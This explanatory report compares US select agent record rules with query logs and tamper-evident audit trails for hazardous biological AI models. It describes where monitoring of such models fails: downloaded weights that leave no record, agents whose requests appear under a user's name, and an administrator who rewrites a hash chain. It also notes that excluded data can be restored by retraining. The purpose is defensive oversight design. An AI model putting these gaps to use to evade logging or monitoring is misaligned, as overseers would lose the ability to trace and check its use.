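# Query logging and audit trails for hazardous biological AI models

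## What select agent laboratories must record, and what a hazardous biological model is

Query logging means storing the requests people send to an AI model and the answers it returns. Operators of ordinary online services do this routinely, for billing and for tracing faults. If a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, the logs might also help an investigator determine who asked for what, and might deter people who know about them. Biology already has a precedent for such records. American laboratories that work with anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must record what they hold, who may handle it and who entered the room, and federal inspectors may arrive unannounced to read those records.

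### The select agent rules

A *select agent* is a pathogen or toxin on the US government's list of those that threaten public, animal or plant health. With some exceptions, nobody may possess one without registering. The Federal Select Agent Program enforces the rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with a branch of the Department of Agriculture, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The rules implement a 2002 bioterrorism statute and have three parallel versions. The version for agents that threaten people is *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 73). The versions for animals and plants are 9 CFR Part 121 and 7 CFR Part 331, respectively.

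Part 73 lists 36 agents and toxins under human health, from Ebola virus and the plague bacterium to ricin, and another eight that threaten both people and animals. Thirteen of the 44 belong to "Tier 1", the group that poses the greatest risk if misused, and laboratories that hold them must take extra security measures. The rules also apply to nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But because the definitions cover only physical material, a genome sequence in a computer file is not a select agent, and neither is a model that can generate such a sequence.

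The exceptions mostly cover small amounts and accidental discoveries. An investigator may keep up to 500 milligrams of tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, without registering. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample is exempt if it secures the sample, reports the agent and, within seven days in most cases, destroys the agent or transfers it to a registered holder.

Everyone else needs a certificate, which covers one physical location (a room, a building or a group of buildings), names the particular agents and activities, and lasts at most three years. The institution must appoint a Responsible Official, who answers for compliance and must be physically present at the site. The Attorney General conducts a security risk assessment of that official and each person who will have access, and the health secretary or the head of APHIS then approves or refuses them.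 People count as having access if they are able to get hold of the agent, even if they never touch it.

Relatively few institutions and people work with select agents. In its report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered institutions, a little over a third of them academic, and 8,902 active risk assessments of individuals. The program denied access to 18 people.

### What the laboratory writes down

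Section 73.17 sets out the record-keeping duties. The Code of Federal Regulations repeats them almost word for word in its sections for animal agents (*Records*, 9 CFR 121.17) and plant agents (7 CFR 331.17, 2005). As of mid-August 2026, all three sections still had the wording the agencies gave them in January 2017.

The inventory comes first. For every pathogen in long-term storage, which means a freezer or some other system that keeps it viable for later, the laboratory records:

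- the name and identifying characteristics, such as the strain;
- the quantity it acquired, when, and from whom;
- the building, room and freezer;
- each removal from storage and each return, with the date and the person;
- what the laboratory used, for what purpose, and what finally became of it.

For toxins, the laboratory must also record the starting and current quantity, and the amount, date and user each time someone draws on the stock. The section does not require a running quantity for living pathogens. This makes sense because bacteria and viruses, unlike toxins, multiply. A trace of culture can become a full flask, so tracking its weight would prove little. Inspectors do count containers, however. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, a guide for the officials who keep these records, the institution is accountable for each vial under each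 inventory number.

CDC or APHIS must authorize any transfer of a select agent between institutions in advance, and the recipient must file a completed form within two business days of the agent's arrival. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must report that immediately. A transfer between two groups under the same certificate also requires a record of the agent or toxin, quantity, date, sender and recipient.

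The laboratory also keeps a current list of everyone with government approval and a record of every entry into an area that contains select agents. The entry record gives the person's name, the name of any escort, and the date and time. Cleaners and repair crews may enter without approval if an approved person escorts them throughout. The section requires the time of entry but not the time of exit, so the record need not show how long anyone stayed. The security rules for smallpox virus are stricter and require after-hours visitors to notify security staff when they enter and leave.

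A laboratory must explain in writing any discrepancy between its records and what is in the freezer. In 2024, institutions reported nine losses of select agents and no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program. One institution later found the missing material, and the program traced the other eight reports to record-keeping problems in which nothing had gone missing. Laboratories must also do a full recount when a collection moves to a new place, when a principal investigator arrives or leaves, and after any theft or loss.

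Section 73.17 also requires the laboratory to have a system to ensure that its records are accurate and legible, that access to them is controlled, and that their "authenticity may be verified". The laboratory decides how to verify authenticity. Other sections of the Code of Federal Regulations require approved staff to immediately report any sign that somebody has altered or compromised the inventory or use records, and require the security plan to provide a backup in case the record-keeping system fails.

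Laboratories must keep these records for three years. They must also produce on request any related information kept elsewhere, such as in laboratory notebooks or the minutes of a biosafety committee. Inspectors review only the relevant portions of such documents, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*.

The government may inspect a laboratory without notice and copy any record that relates to the regulated work. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Its inspectors go through section 17 clause by clause using the *Inspection Checklist for Records*, marking each item yes, no or not applicable. Once filled in, the form is sensitive information.

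### Kinds of biological model

A *biological model* is an AI model that predicts, analyzes or designs biological molecules, genomes or experiments. The term covers quite different kinds of model, which matters for logging because the kind of model determines what a request looks like.

A structure predictor takes a protein's amino acid sequence, written as a string of letters, and returns the three-dimensional shape the protein is likely to fold into. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3. A biochemist studying a digestive enzyme can paste in its sequence and see where on the surface a drug might bind, without first needing months of experiments to find the shape.

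A sequence designer works in the opposite direction. The user specifies a property, and the model proposes sequences that should have it. One benign use is in gene therapy, where doctors use the shell of an adeno-associated virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Some patients are already immune to that virus, and their bodies may clear the carrier before it reaches those cells. A designer trained on the genomes of this virus can suggest variants of the carrier that existing immunity does not stop.

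The third kind is a general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that developers adapt for biology by training it further on scientific text or connecting it to biological databases and software. A graduate student might ask it why her cell cultures keep dying and get a list of things to check. People write their requests in ordinary English, so the record is readable text, whereas a structure predictor's record consists largely of letter strings and coordinates. The boundary between these kinds of model is blurring because a language model can operate a specialist tool for a person, so the "user" of a sequence designer may be another program.

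A biological model is *hazardous* if it could materially help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most biological models are not hazardous. A laboratory can look up whether it holds a select agent, but a developer has to judge whether its model is hazardous. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose four risk levels and concede that there is no established best practice for assigning them. Their main criterion is how useful a model's capabilities are for misuse. They rate a model higher if it was trained or tested on new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything documented, or can generalize across many organisms. They would prefer a full assessment, which would also weigh who might misuse the model and how likely they are to succeed, but they acknowledge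 that many developers lack the expertise and money for one.

### Weights, and where the model runs

How much a developer can know about a model's use depends on what the developer releases. A trained model consists of code, which defines its architecture, and *weights*, the numbers set during training that encode what the model has learned. Anyone with both and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer, train it further, share copies and remove any safeguards the developer built in. A developer that publishes the weights openly has no practical way to recall them. Withholding the weights but publishing the code and training data gives weaker protection than withholding all three, because a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

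The alternative is *hosted access*. The model stays on its operator's computers, and users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. Every request passes through the operator, who can count, refuse or store requests. Users also benefit because they don't need the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

Many developers use both arrangements. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold3 through an interface, and lets users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers its broad protein model ESM3 through an API and has released a smaller version openly for academic research. As a middle course, some interfaces let customers train the hosted model further on their own data without seeing the weights. Carter and Butchello also suggest that developers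 of riskier models could let researchers work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks downloads.

*Managed access* means letting only users who meet stated criteria use a model, with stricter criteria for riskier models. The practice is older than the current worry about AI. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, has long required users to have an institutional email address and agree to its terms. In Carter and Butchello's scheme, the criteria for using a hosted model are the same as those for downloading a model one level less risky, except at the lowest level, because the operator can monitor how a hosted model is used.

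| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designer of gene-therapy carriers | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
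| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the model | The same, with a reason for access |

The checks behind these phrases get stricter from the lowest level to the highest. An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working email address or phone number and a plausible affiliation. To establish a reason for access, the operator might hold a video call or look at a passport, and then check publications or conference records. For a specific project, it would look at grant documents or call a colleague. The developer or the hosting platform makes all of these checks itself, and the scheme is a proposal with no legal force. At level 2, anyone may use the hosted model without an identity check, so the operator could store every request and still not know who sent it.

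### Query logs and audit trails

A *query log* is the stored record of who sent each request to a model, when they sent it, and what the input and output were. Carter and Butchello recommend that operators watch for unusual use, and note that operators can log any flags this raises. A log of flags alone would hold much less than a query log, since it would omit every request that the monitoring system did not flag.

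An *audit trail* is a log that its keeper has organized and protected so that someone else can reconstruct who did what and check that nothing has changed. If an operator keeps all requests in a database that any of its administrators can edit, the database is a query log, however complete it is. It becomes an audit trail only when an outsider could tell that a row had been deleted or rewritten.

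Both definitions assume that users send their requests to an operator who runs the model. When users run downloaded weights themselves, the requests never leave their computer, and there is no log unless they choose to keep one.

Section 73.17 deals in freezers, vials, doors and named people. Which of the records it requires has a counterpart in computing?

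## What a query log contains, and how it compares with laboratory records

Most of those laboratory records have a counterpart in computing, although some of the matches are poor. Much of the detailed work on what goes into a query log comes from researchers who study AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software. Most of these researchers did not have biology in mind, but the log fields they list suit biological models fairly well.

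### The fields

Three fields record who is asking and why. The *user* is a person whose identity the operator has checked, not just an account name. The *institution* is the university or company the operator has confirmed the user belongs to. The *declared project* is the user's statement of what the work is for, which corresponds to the "purpose of use" that a laboratory records for a select agent.

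These fields matter more in biology than elsewhere. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that keyword filters and output screening suit biology badly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological molecule will do. They instead propose three tiers of customer checks, borrowed from anti-money-laundering rules. If they are right, a reviewer will often learn more from the user's name and declared project than from the sequence. The declared project is only a claim, so it becomes useful when a reviewer can compare it with a grant document or with what the user then asked for.

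The *time* field gives the start and end of the session and the moment of each request. The *model version* identifies the exact weights that produced the response, preferably by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if anything in the data changes. A product name is too vague, since an operator can update a hosted model without renaming it. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes this problem in a comparison of a screening system for genome-editing plans with several hosted language models. The deployed versions changed between the two rounds of tests, and the verdicts changed with them. *Settings* are the options a user can vary, such as how many designs to produce and how much randomness to allow.

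The *input* is everything the model received, including uploaded files, and the *output* is everything it returned. If the log stores only the input, rerunning the model later may not reproduce the output. Ali and colleagues note that identical queries to hosted language models do not always get identical verdicts, even at a fixed randomness setting. A specialist model may be easier to rerun if the operator kept the old weights and the *seed*, the number that starts the model's random choices.

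*Tool calls* are the requests a model makes to other software, for example when a chatbot runs a structure predictor. The log needs to include the details of each call as well as the fact that it happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that notes an agent's database query but omits the search terms and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, records what the model proposed separately from what the software then ran, and adds who approved the step and what the approver saw on screen.

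Opinions differ on whether to log the model's reasoning too. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, including plans an agent considered and rejected. For a hazardous model, the rejected plans could be revealing, but they would also add much more text to review.

The last two fields come from the operator. A *flag* records what a monitoring system identified as suspicious and which rule triggered the flag. The *reviewer's decision* records who looked at the flag, when, and what they concluded. An empty flag field could mean either that the system checked and found nothing or that it never checked. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for genome-editing agents, avoids this ambiguity. Its biosecurity screen reads only certain declared fields, such as the source organism and the function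 of the inserted gene. If those fields contain nothing it can screen, it marks the design "unassessed" instead of passing it as harmless.

### One invented record

Suppose a chemist wants a fat-digesting enzyme, a lipase, that survives a hot laundry wash. The person, university and model below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Ana Lindqvist, account 20417; identity checked by video call on 3 March 2026 |
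| Institution | Northmere University, chemistry department; confirmed by institutional email |
| Declared project | Heat-stable lipase for laundry detergent; grant letter on file |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 14:02 to 15:37; six requests |
| Model version | Sequence designer 2.3; hash of weights begins 7c41e9 |
| Settings | 200 designs per request; low randomness; seed 8812; 14 positions around the active site held fixed |
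| Input | One lipase sequence of 271 amino acids from a soil bacterium; target: stable at 70 °C |
| Output | 1,200 sequences, each with a predicted stability score |
| Tool calls | Structure predictor on the 20 best designs; 20 searches of a public protein database |
| Flags | One: more designs in a day than this user's average |
| Reviewer's decision | Closed as legitimate on 15 September by reviewer 6: the volume fits the project, and the designs resemble known lipases |

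The table describes the input and output. A log of full content would hold the 271 letters themselves and all 1,200 sequences.

Even then, the log would miss the final selection, which is the step that matters most in the laboratory. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends preserving the whole path of a protein design, from the inputs and constraints through the tools and candidates to the final selection. The operator sees only the early part of that path. A week later, Lindqvist will probably choose three or four enzymes to make and record the choice in her own notebook, and the operator will never know which ones.

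### Three depths of logging

An operator can record these fields in more or less detail. The least detailed option is *metadata only*, which records who used the model, when, which version, how many requests they made and how long the requests were, but not their content. This is enough to establish that Lindqvist used the model on 14 September, and how heavily. It also supports the simple monitoring that several experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello had in mind, in which an operator watches the number and pattern of queries and runs extra checks on heavy users. But metadata would not distinguish a harmless lipase from a toxin if both were 271 amino acids long.

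The middle option adds *hashes* of the inputs and outputs but still discards the content. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, gives a sample log entry of this kind and argues that hashing keeps logs auditable while storing less private material. In biology, this holds for only a narrow set of questions. For example, if investigators find a sequence on someone's laptop, they can hash it and search the log. A match is strong evidence that exactly this sequence passed through the model, and the entry gives the account and the time.

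An investigator can conclude very little from a failed match. If the laptop's owner changed a single amino acid, the hash is completely different. Hashes also can't show whether two sequences are similar, which is what most of a biologist's questions would be about. If the operator hashed each batch of 200 designs as one file, a single design from the batch will match nothing. A stray line break can also prevent a match. Each sequence therefore needs its own hash, computed from a standard format.

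Only *full-content* logs let a reviewer see what the user wanted, what the model supplied and how closely it resembled something dangerous. Reviewers can also use them to answer questions that nobody could have asked at the time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes work in which existing screening methods could not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern, and revised methods did substantially better. An operator can run an improved method over last year's outputs if it logged their full content, but not if it logged only hashes.

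A full log of a hazardous model may itself contain hazardous designs, and would then need guarding about as carefully as the model's weights. Even outside biology, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete log as a high-value target because it may hold personal data and access credentials.

A poor choice of logging depth is hard to correct later. Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was broken, however many events it holds. For example, if a rule forbids requesting variants of a listed toxin without approval, a metadata log with ten million entries cannot show whether anyone broke it. An operator should therefore write down the questions it expects to face before it decides what to store. It could vary the depth by model, keeping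 metadata for a low-risk structure predictor and full content for a high-risk designer.

### Matching the records one by one

With the fields settled, the records that section 73.17 requires can be set beside their nearest equivalents.

| Laboratory record | Nearest counterpart for a biological model |
|---|---|
| Inventory: agent, strain, source, freezer | Register of weights and restricted datasets: version, hash, origin, servers that hold a copy |
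| Removal from storage and return | Each occasion when someone reads or copies the weights file |
| Transfer to another institution | Release of weights to a named recipient |
| List of approved people | List of verified user accounts |
| Entry to a room: name, date, time | Session: user, date, time |
| Agent used and purpose | Input, output and declared project |
| Written explanation of a discrepancy | Written explanation of a gap in the log |
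| Certificate for inactivated material | Test results for a model with some capabilities removed |

Datasets belong in the register because a skilled user can rebuild a model from its code and data.

The list of approved people is probably the closest match between laboratory records and query logs, and it has the same small problems in both. According to CDC slides on select agent records, the name on an entry record may differ from the name on the approval because someone married or uses a nickname. The slides also mention approved people who don't need to handle the agents, such as administrators and IT staff. For a hosted model, IT staff are the main concern because a system administrator may be able to copy the weights without ever opening a session. A list that covers only the people who send queries therefore omits some of those with the most access.

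A session record contains more information than an entry record. The door log shows that somebody went in, but the CDC's slides include the question of whether the room contained a select agent at the time. A session record at least names the model, and with full logging it contains everything the user did with it. It is weaker evidence of identity, because anyone with the password can use an account, while a colleague at the door can be recognized by sight.

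Discrepancies are harder to find in a query log than in laboratory records. A laboratory can compare its inventory list with the contents of the freezer, but an operator with a single log has nothing to compare it with, and a request that the system failed to record leaves no visible gap. Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem that a log alone does not distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. Numbering the requests would also help, as would comparing the log with a separate count such as the billing records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design with a second record, which would serve the same purpose for an operator as the freezer does for a laboratory. The agent writes its own account of what it did, three other programs independently capture what it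 actually ran, and software scores how well the two versions agree.

### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Copies

In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the National Research Council advised the government to drop vial counts for living agents, except during transfers, because they give a false sense of security. Microbes multiply, so a thief could take a small sample and grow more without removing a vial. The Council wanted laboratories to record which agents they have and where, who has access and when, and what the material is for. It did not propose changing the rule on toxin quantities.

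An inventory is even less likely to reveal the theft of model weights than the theft of microbes. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the register would still match after a theft, and the copy works immediately, without anything having to be grown. The Council's advice to track access and not to rely on an inventory to reveal a loss therefore applies more strongly to weights than to bacteria. For weights, this means recording who can read the file and each time someone does. Laboratories keep their records for three years, which the Federal Select Agent Program counts from the "final disposition" of the material, such as its destruction. Nobody can say when that period starts for a file that may have been copied.

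#### Inactivation

Under *§ 121.17 Records* in the *eCFR*, the government's online edition of the regulations, laboratories that kill an agent so that they can handle or ship it freely must, among other things, describe the method and the test for surviving agent, and send a signed certificate with the material. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model whose developer left virus data out of its training. Unlike killing a bacterium, however, leaving out data can be at least partly reversed by further training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of its authors further trained Evo 2, an openly available genome model, on the kind of human-virus sequences its developers had excluded, and got better predictions of such sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents skilled at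 programming could do this kind of retraining for people. A certificate for a filtered model would therefore describe the model only as it was when it was released.

#### Working material

The laboratory inventory also covers only long-term storage. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's guidance, cultures in an ongoing experiment count as working stock and need no inventory entry, although they must stay in a registered room with approved staff. As a rule of thumb, working stock becomes long-term storage after about 30 days. The National Research Council wanted accountability for working cultures too, whether in dishes or in laboratory animals, but by recording access rather than counting containers.

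A log of every request is thus more detailed than the inventory rule requires, much like an entry for each petri dish. The guidance lets a laboratory file 14 mouse lung samples from one experiment under a single reference number, as long as the record gives the total. An operator could likewise log a large automated batch as one entry with a count, but it would lose the detail of each request.

#### Notebooks

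Inspectors read only the relevant parts of a laboratory notebook, and the government does not get a running copy. The laboratory rule requires a record of the purpose of use, which might take one line. A full-content chatbot log, by contrast, contains a researcher's half-formed hypotheses, her failed ideas and the basic questions she would rather not ask a colleague, in order and with timestamps.

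The select agent rules are decent precedent for logging metadata together with a declared project, but poor precedent for storing everything a scientist types. An operator could try to copy the inspectors' restraint by letting reviewers open only the relevant passages. But while a scientist can turn to the right page of a notebook, a person or program would have to read all of the thousands of chat sessions to find those passages.

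### What never reaches the log

Downloaded weights create the largest gap in query logs. The developer can still keep a register of who took which version, when, and on what terms. Carter and Butchello suggest licenses that forbid recipients of medium- and high-risk models from passing them on. Such a license will restrain a university, but it produces no record when somebody ignores it.

The select agent rules require whoever holds an agent, not whoever supplied it, to keep records. The equivalent rule for models would require recipients of the weights to log their use. That seems workable for a university that runs a model on its own servers for its own staff, but an anonymous download leaves no identifiable person to hold to the rule. The mixed arrangements that developers now use also leave gaps. With AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind could log everyone who uses its interface but not the academics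 who run downloaded copies, so the log would omit the people able to run the model themselves.

The log also doesn't cover local copies of outputs. Once Lindqvist has downloaded her 1,200 sequences, she can edit them, combine them or email them to a friend without adding anything to the log, whose last entry is at 15:37.

Software agents cause a different problem, because their requests do reach the log but under a misleading name. Lindqvist could leave an agent working overnight and find 4,000 requests attributed to her in the morning, though she may have read none of them. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in such systems as a chain from the user to an agent, then through its tools to an outside service. A log can easily record the last program to act and omit the earlier links.

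Several designs try to preserve the chain of delegation. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, each run opens with an "envelope" that records its trigger, the versions of the agent, model and instructions in use, and who delegated the authority. The worked example is an agent that investigates a database failure for the on-call engineer. *Agent Flight Recorder* covers agents that hand work to other agents. The log entry identifies the requesting agent, points to the matching event in that agent's log, and gives the limits of the delegated authority. If the two agents belong to different organizations, the design calls for a signed token so that outsiders can verify the delegation.

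All of this depends on people other than the model's operator. The *Singapore Consensus* assigns the job of keeping the trails coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. In a biology project, that might be the user's university or a small company, while the operator of the sequence designer sees only an account, a sequence and a time. Carter and Butchello mention that basic user checks can help keep bots away from a hosted model, but a verified scientist who runs a bot will pass them. The laboratory rules offer little guidance. Their closest provision is an escort for unapproved visitors, but a person could not supervise 4,000 requests in a night the same way.

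### The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal

Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed something close to a select agent list for data. Their Biosecurity Data Levels run from BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of biological data without restrictions, to BDL-4, which covers data on what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the paper, however, the group endorsed data controls, not the five levels themselves, which are meant to help design those controls.

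The proposal requires records of data use but not of model use. From BDL-1 upward, data holders would log who accessed or changed the data, when and how. They would also do "intent logging", which the paper doesn't define but which presumably means recording something like a declared project. At BDL-0, monitoring is optional. The data holder's log would therefore include a developer who trains a model on BDL-1 data, but not the people who later query that model.

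The top two levels come closer to a query log. Their data would stay inside a *trusted research environment*, a secured computer system to which researchers bring their code and from which only checked results may leave. Some existing environments of this kind, built for health records, publish a log of every job run on the real data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from exporting the weights of models trained in the trusted environment on high-hazard content. This is the part of the proposal most like a high-containment laboratory with an entry log, because anyone who wants to use such a model would have to do so inside, where the host can record it.

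The scheme has no legal force and would govern only newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that audit logs work only if every tool and storage system feeds them, and that people often resist this because of the perceived paperwork. They want the logs to carry cryptographic signatures, a more specific authenticity requirement than the select agent rules contain.

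## How a log can be made tamper-evident

The select agent rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require a laboratory to be able to verify that its records are authentic, but let the laboratory choose the method. They are more specific about smallpox virus, which laboratories must store in "tamper-evident systems". A system is *tamper-evident* if a later change leaves a detectable trace, even if nothing prevents the change. For example, anyone can open a freezer door that has a paper seal across it, but not without tearing the seal. The record-keeping section does not require any kind of seal on records.

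A query log's administrator could falsify it more easily than anyone else. Ordinary users of a hosted model don't have access to the database where the operator stores the log. An administrator can rewrite a row, repeat the change in the backups and delete the entry that recorded the edit. He might do this to protect a friend, or because his employer wants to hide from an inspector that a flag went unread for a month. Passwords and access limits do little to stop him, because he usually manages them.

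In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach assumed that the keeper of a log is untrustworthy and asked how outside auditors could detect tampering. They wanted an alternative to the commercial "write-only" storage devices of the time, which were secure only if they worked correctly. AI has revived interest in the problem. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a recurring duty in auditing, finance and healthcare to reconstruct which evidence informed an AI-assisted decision and to show that nobody altered the record.

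The usual methods all use hashes. They work because nobody knows a practical way to find a *collision* (two different inputs with the same hash) for a good modern hash function.

### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash covers the content of the entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

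hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is entry number j, H is the hash function, and ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a string of zeros.

The table shows three chained entries from the invented log of Ana Lindqvist's search for a laundry enzyme. The hashes are also invented, and are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
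|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, Lindqvist, 200 lipase variants | 0000 | a91f |
| 2 | 14:09, Varga, 50 variants of a listed toxin | a91f | 3c70 |
| 3 | 14:15, Lindqvist, 200 lipase variants | 3c70 | 77be |

Suppose the administrator later changes the name in entry 2 from Varga to Lindqvist. Whether anyone can detect the change depends on how thorough the administrator is.

1. If he changes only the name, anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets e5d2, while the log still has 3c70.
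2. If he replaces the hash of entry 2 with e5d2, it no longer matches entry 3, which still has 3c70 as its previous hash.
3. If he corrects entry 3 as well, its own hash changes from 77be to 1b48. The chain is now consistent again, and nobody can see the forgery from the log alone.

In the third case, only someone who wrote down the hash 77be before the change can detect it. A hash chain therefore protects against an administrator only if the latest hash regularly goes to someone he does not control.

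That person needs to keep only a single hash to check the whole history that led up to it. Kao proves that anyone who produces two different logs with the same final hash has also found a collision, and that the chance of success is at most *n* times the chance of finding a collision directly, where *n* is the number of entries in the longer log. For a good hash function, that chance is negligible even with a billion entries. The saved hash can't be used to check later entries, so if an inspector last noted a hash on Monday, the administrator can still rewrite or delete Tuesday's entries.

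Kao also hashes each field of a record separately, so that every record has the same length. A record's size could otherwise reveal, for example, whether a user submitted a short protein or a whole genome. The proofs assume that any two different events differ in at least one of the hashed fields. If an operator leaves the model's settings out of those fields, two requests that differ only in their settings produce identical evidence.

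### Hash trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To show that Lindqvist's first request belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator would have to supply everything that came after it. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the documentation for a widely used piece of logging software, explains the idea with four records:

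```
          H
       /     \
      C       G
     / \     / \
    A   B   D   F
    1   2   3   4
```

A, B, D and F are the hashes of records 1 to 4. C is the hash of A and B together, G is the hash of D and F, and H, the *tree head*, is the hash of C and G. A change to any record changes every hash above it, including the head.

To prove that record 1 is in the log, the operator supplies the record and two hashes, B and G. The inspector hashes the record to get A, combines A with B to get C, and combines C with G. If the result equals the tree head she already holds, the record is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The inspector receives only hashes of other people's requests.

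The operator can prove in a similar way that it has only added to the log. Suppose the log had two records yesterday, and the inspector noted its head, C. Today the head is H. The operator supplies G, and she checks that C and G together produce H. If somebody had altered record 1 or 2 overnight, C and G would not produce today's head.

Crosby and Wallach require both kinds of proof from an untrusted logger. In their tests, their version of the tree handled more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second. That rate allows over 150 million new events a day, so computing speed is unlikely to limit the log of a specialist biological model.

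Google's account of such logs separates the checks every user should make from a full audit, which requires downloading the entire dataset. Google expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do this. An investigator would need a full audit to prove that an account *never* requested a certain toxin, because a tree ordered by time offers no short proof that something is absent. For a hazardous model, the auditor might also need the full content of the requests, which few operators would readily share.

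### Keys held in hardware

Hashes show that a record has changed but not who wrote it, so operators also use digital signatures. An operator can sign every entry or tree head with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A forger who lacks the private key then can't make a replacement that passes the check.

But an administrator may well have the private key if it is stored in a file on the server. Operators therefore often keep important keys in a *hardware security module*, a device that creates the key internally, signs data on request and is built never to release the key. Some computers contain a chip that also blocks the use of a key unless the machine started with approved software. As each program loads, the computer sends the chip a hash of it, and the chip compares the result with the expected value. A signed statement of what a machine is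 running is called an *attestation*.

*Synthesis Tamper-evident Attestation and Molecular Provenance* (STAMP) extends the method to physical DNA. STAMP would put a signing device inside a DNA synthesizer, which would write a 120-letter cryptographic barcode into every piece of DNA it makes. The barcode would show that the DNA came from a registered, untampered machine and that nobody had significantly modified it since, but not who designed the sequence or why.

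The talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes software from the company EQTY Lab that uses security features in Nvidia and Intel chips to issue certificates for AI computations. The speaker calls the certificates tamper-proof, which is a stronger claim than tamper-evident and would need independent testing.

Hardware prevents an administrator from copying the key, but he may still be able to use it. Kao proves that an attacker who can have any events he likes signed still can't produce valid evidence for an event that the signer never processed. But if he sends the signer a false event, he gets a valid signature on it. Kao writes that valid evidence can only come from honest executions, which is true only if the program that feeds the signer reports events accurately. Kao also expects attackers to suppress evidence,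 but none of the paper's three proofs covers an event that never reached the signer.

### Append-only public logs

The inspector in these examples has to keep a hash that the administrator can't change. An *append-only public log* can keep the hash where everyone can check it. Anyone can read the log, and new entries can be added, but old ones can't be altered or removed. A model operator could post its signed tree head there every hour. The post would reveal no queries because a tree head is only a hash, but if the operator later rewrote any records covered by that hash, someone could prove it.

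Websites already depend on a system like this, called Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to recognize genuine websites, which gives criminals a reason to obtain false ones. Under Certificate Transparency, the companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, and independent monitors and auditors check that this happens. They also need to compare what they see, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different readers.

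The operator of a biological model could likewise send a signed receipt with every answer, so that Lindqvist or her university could check that all six of her requests reached the log. On the web, a bank wants to find false certificates issued in its name and will complain about them, but a user who requested something dangerous from a biological model would be glad if the operator lost the request. Receipts would therefore mainly reveal missing harmless queries.

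With hourly posts, an administrator has up to an hour to alter an entry before its hash becomes public. Crosby and Wallach accept a similar limit. Their design protects events logged before the log's keeper turned dishonest, and it assumes that the clients who submit events are trustworthy. For a query log, the client would usually be the operator's own model server, which the same administrator may run.

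### The Biodesign Metadata Exchange

A design on a computer can't infect anyone. Most laboratories that want to turn one into DNA order it from a synthesis company, so the company is a natural place to check a design's history. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), which describes a way to screen orders without revealing them, recommended logging hazardous designs so that screeners could recognize them later. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) raised the possibility of attaching a signed certificate to each design, stating the functions the user had asked for. Synthesis companies could demand this certificate before filling an order.

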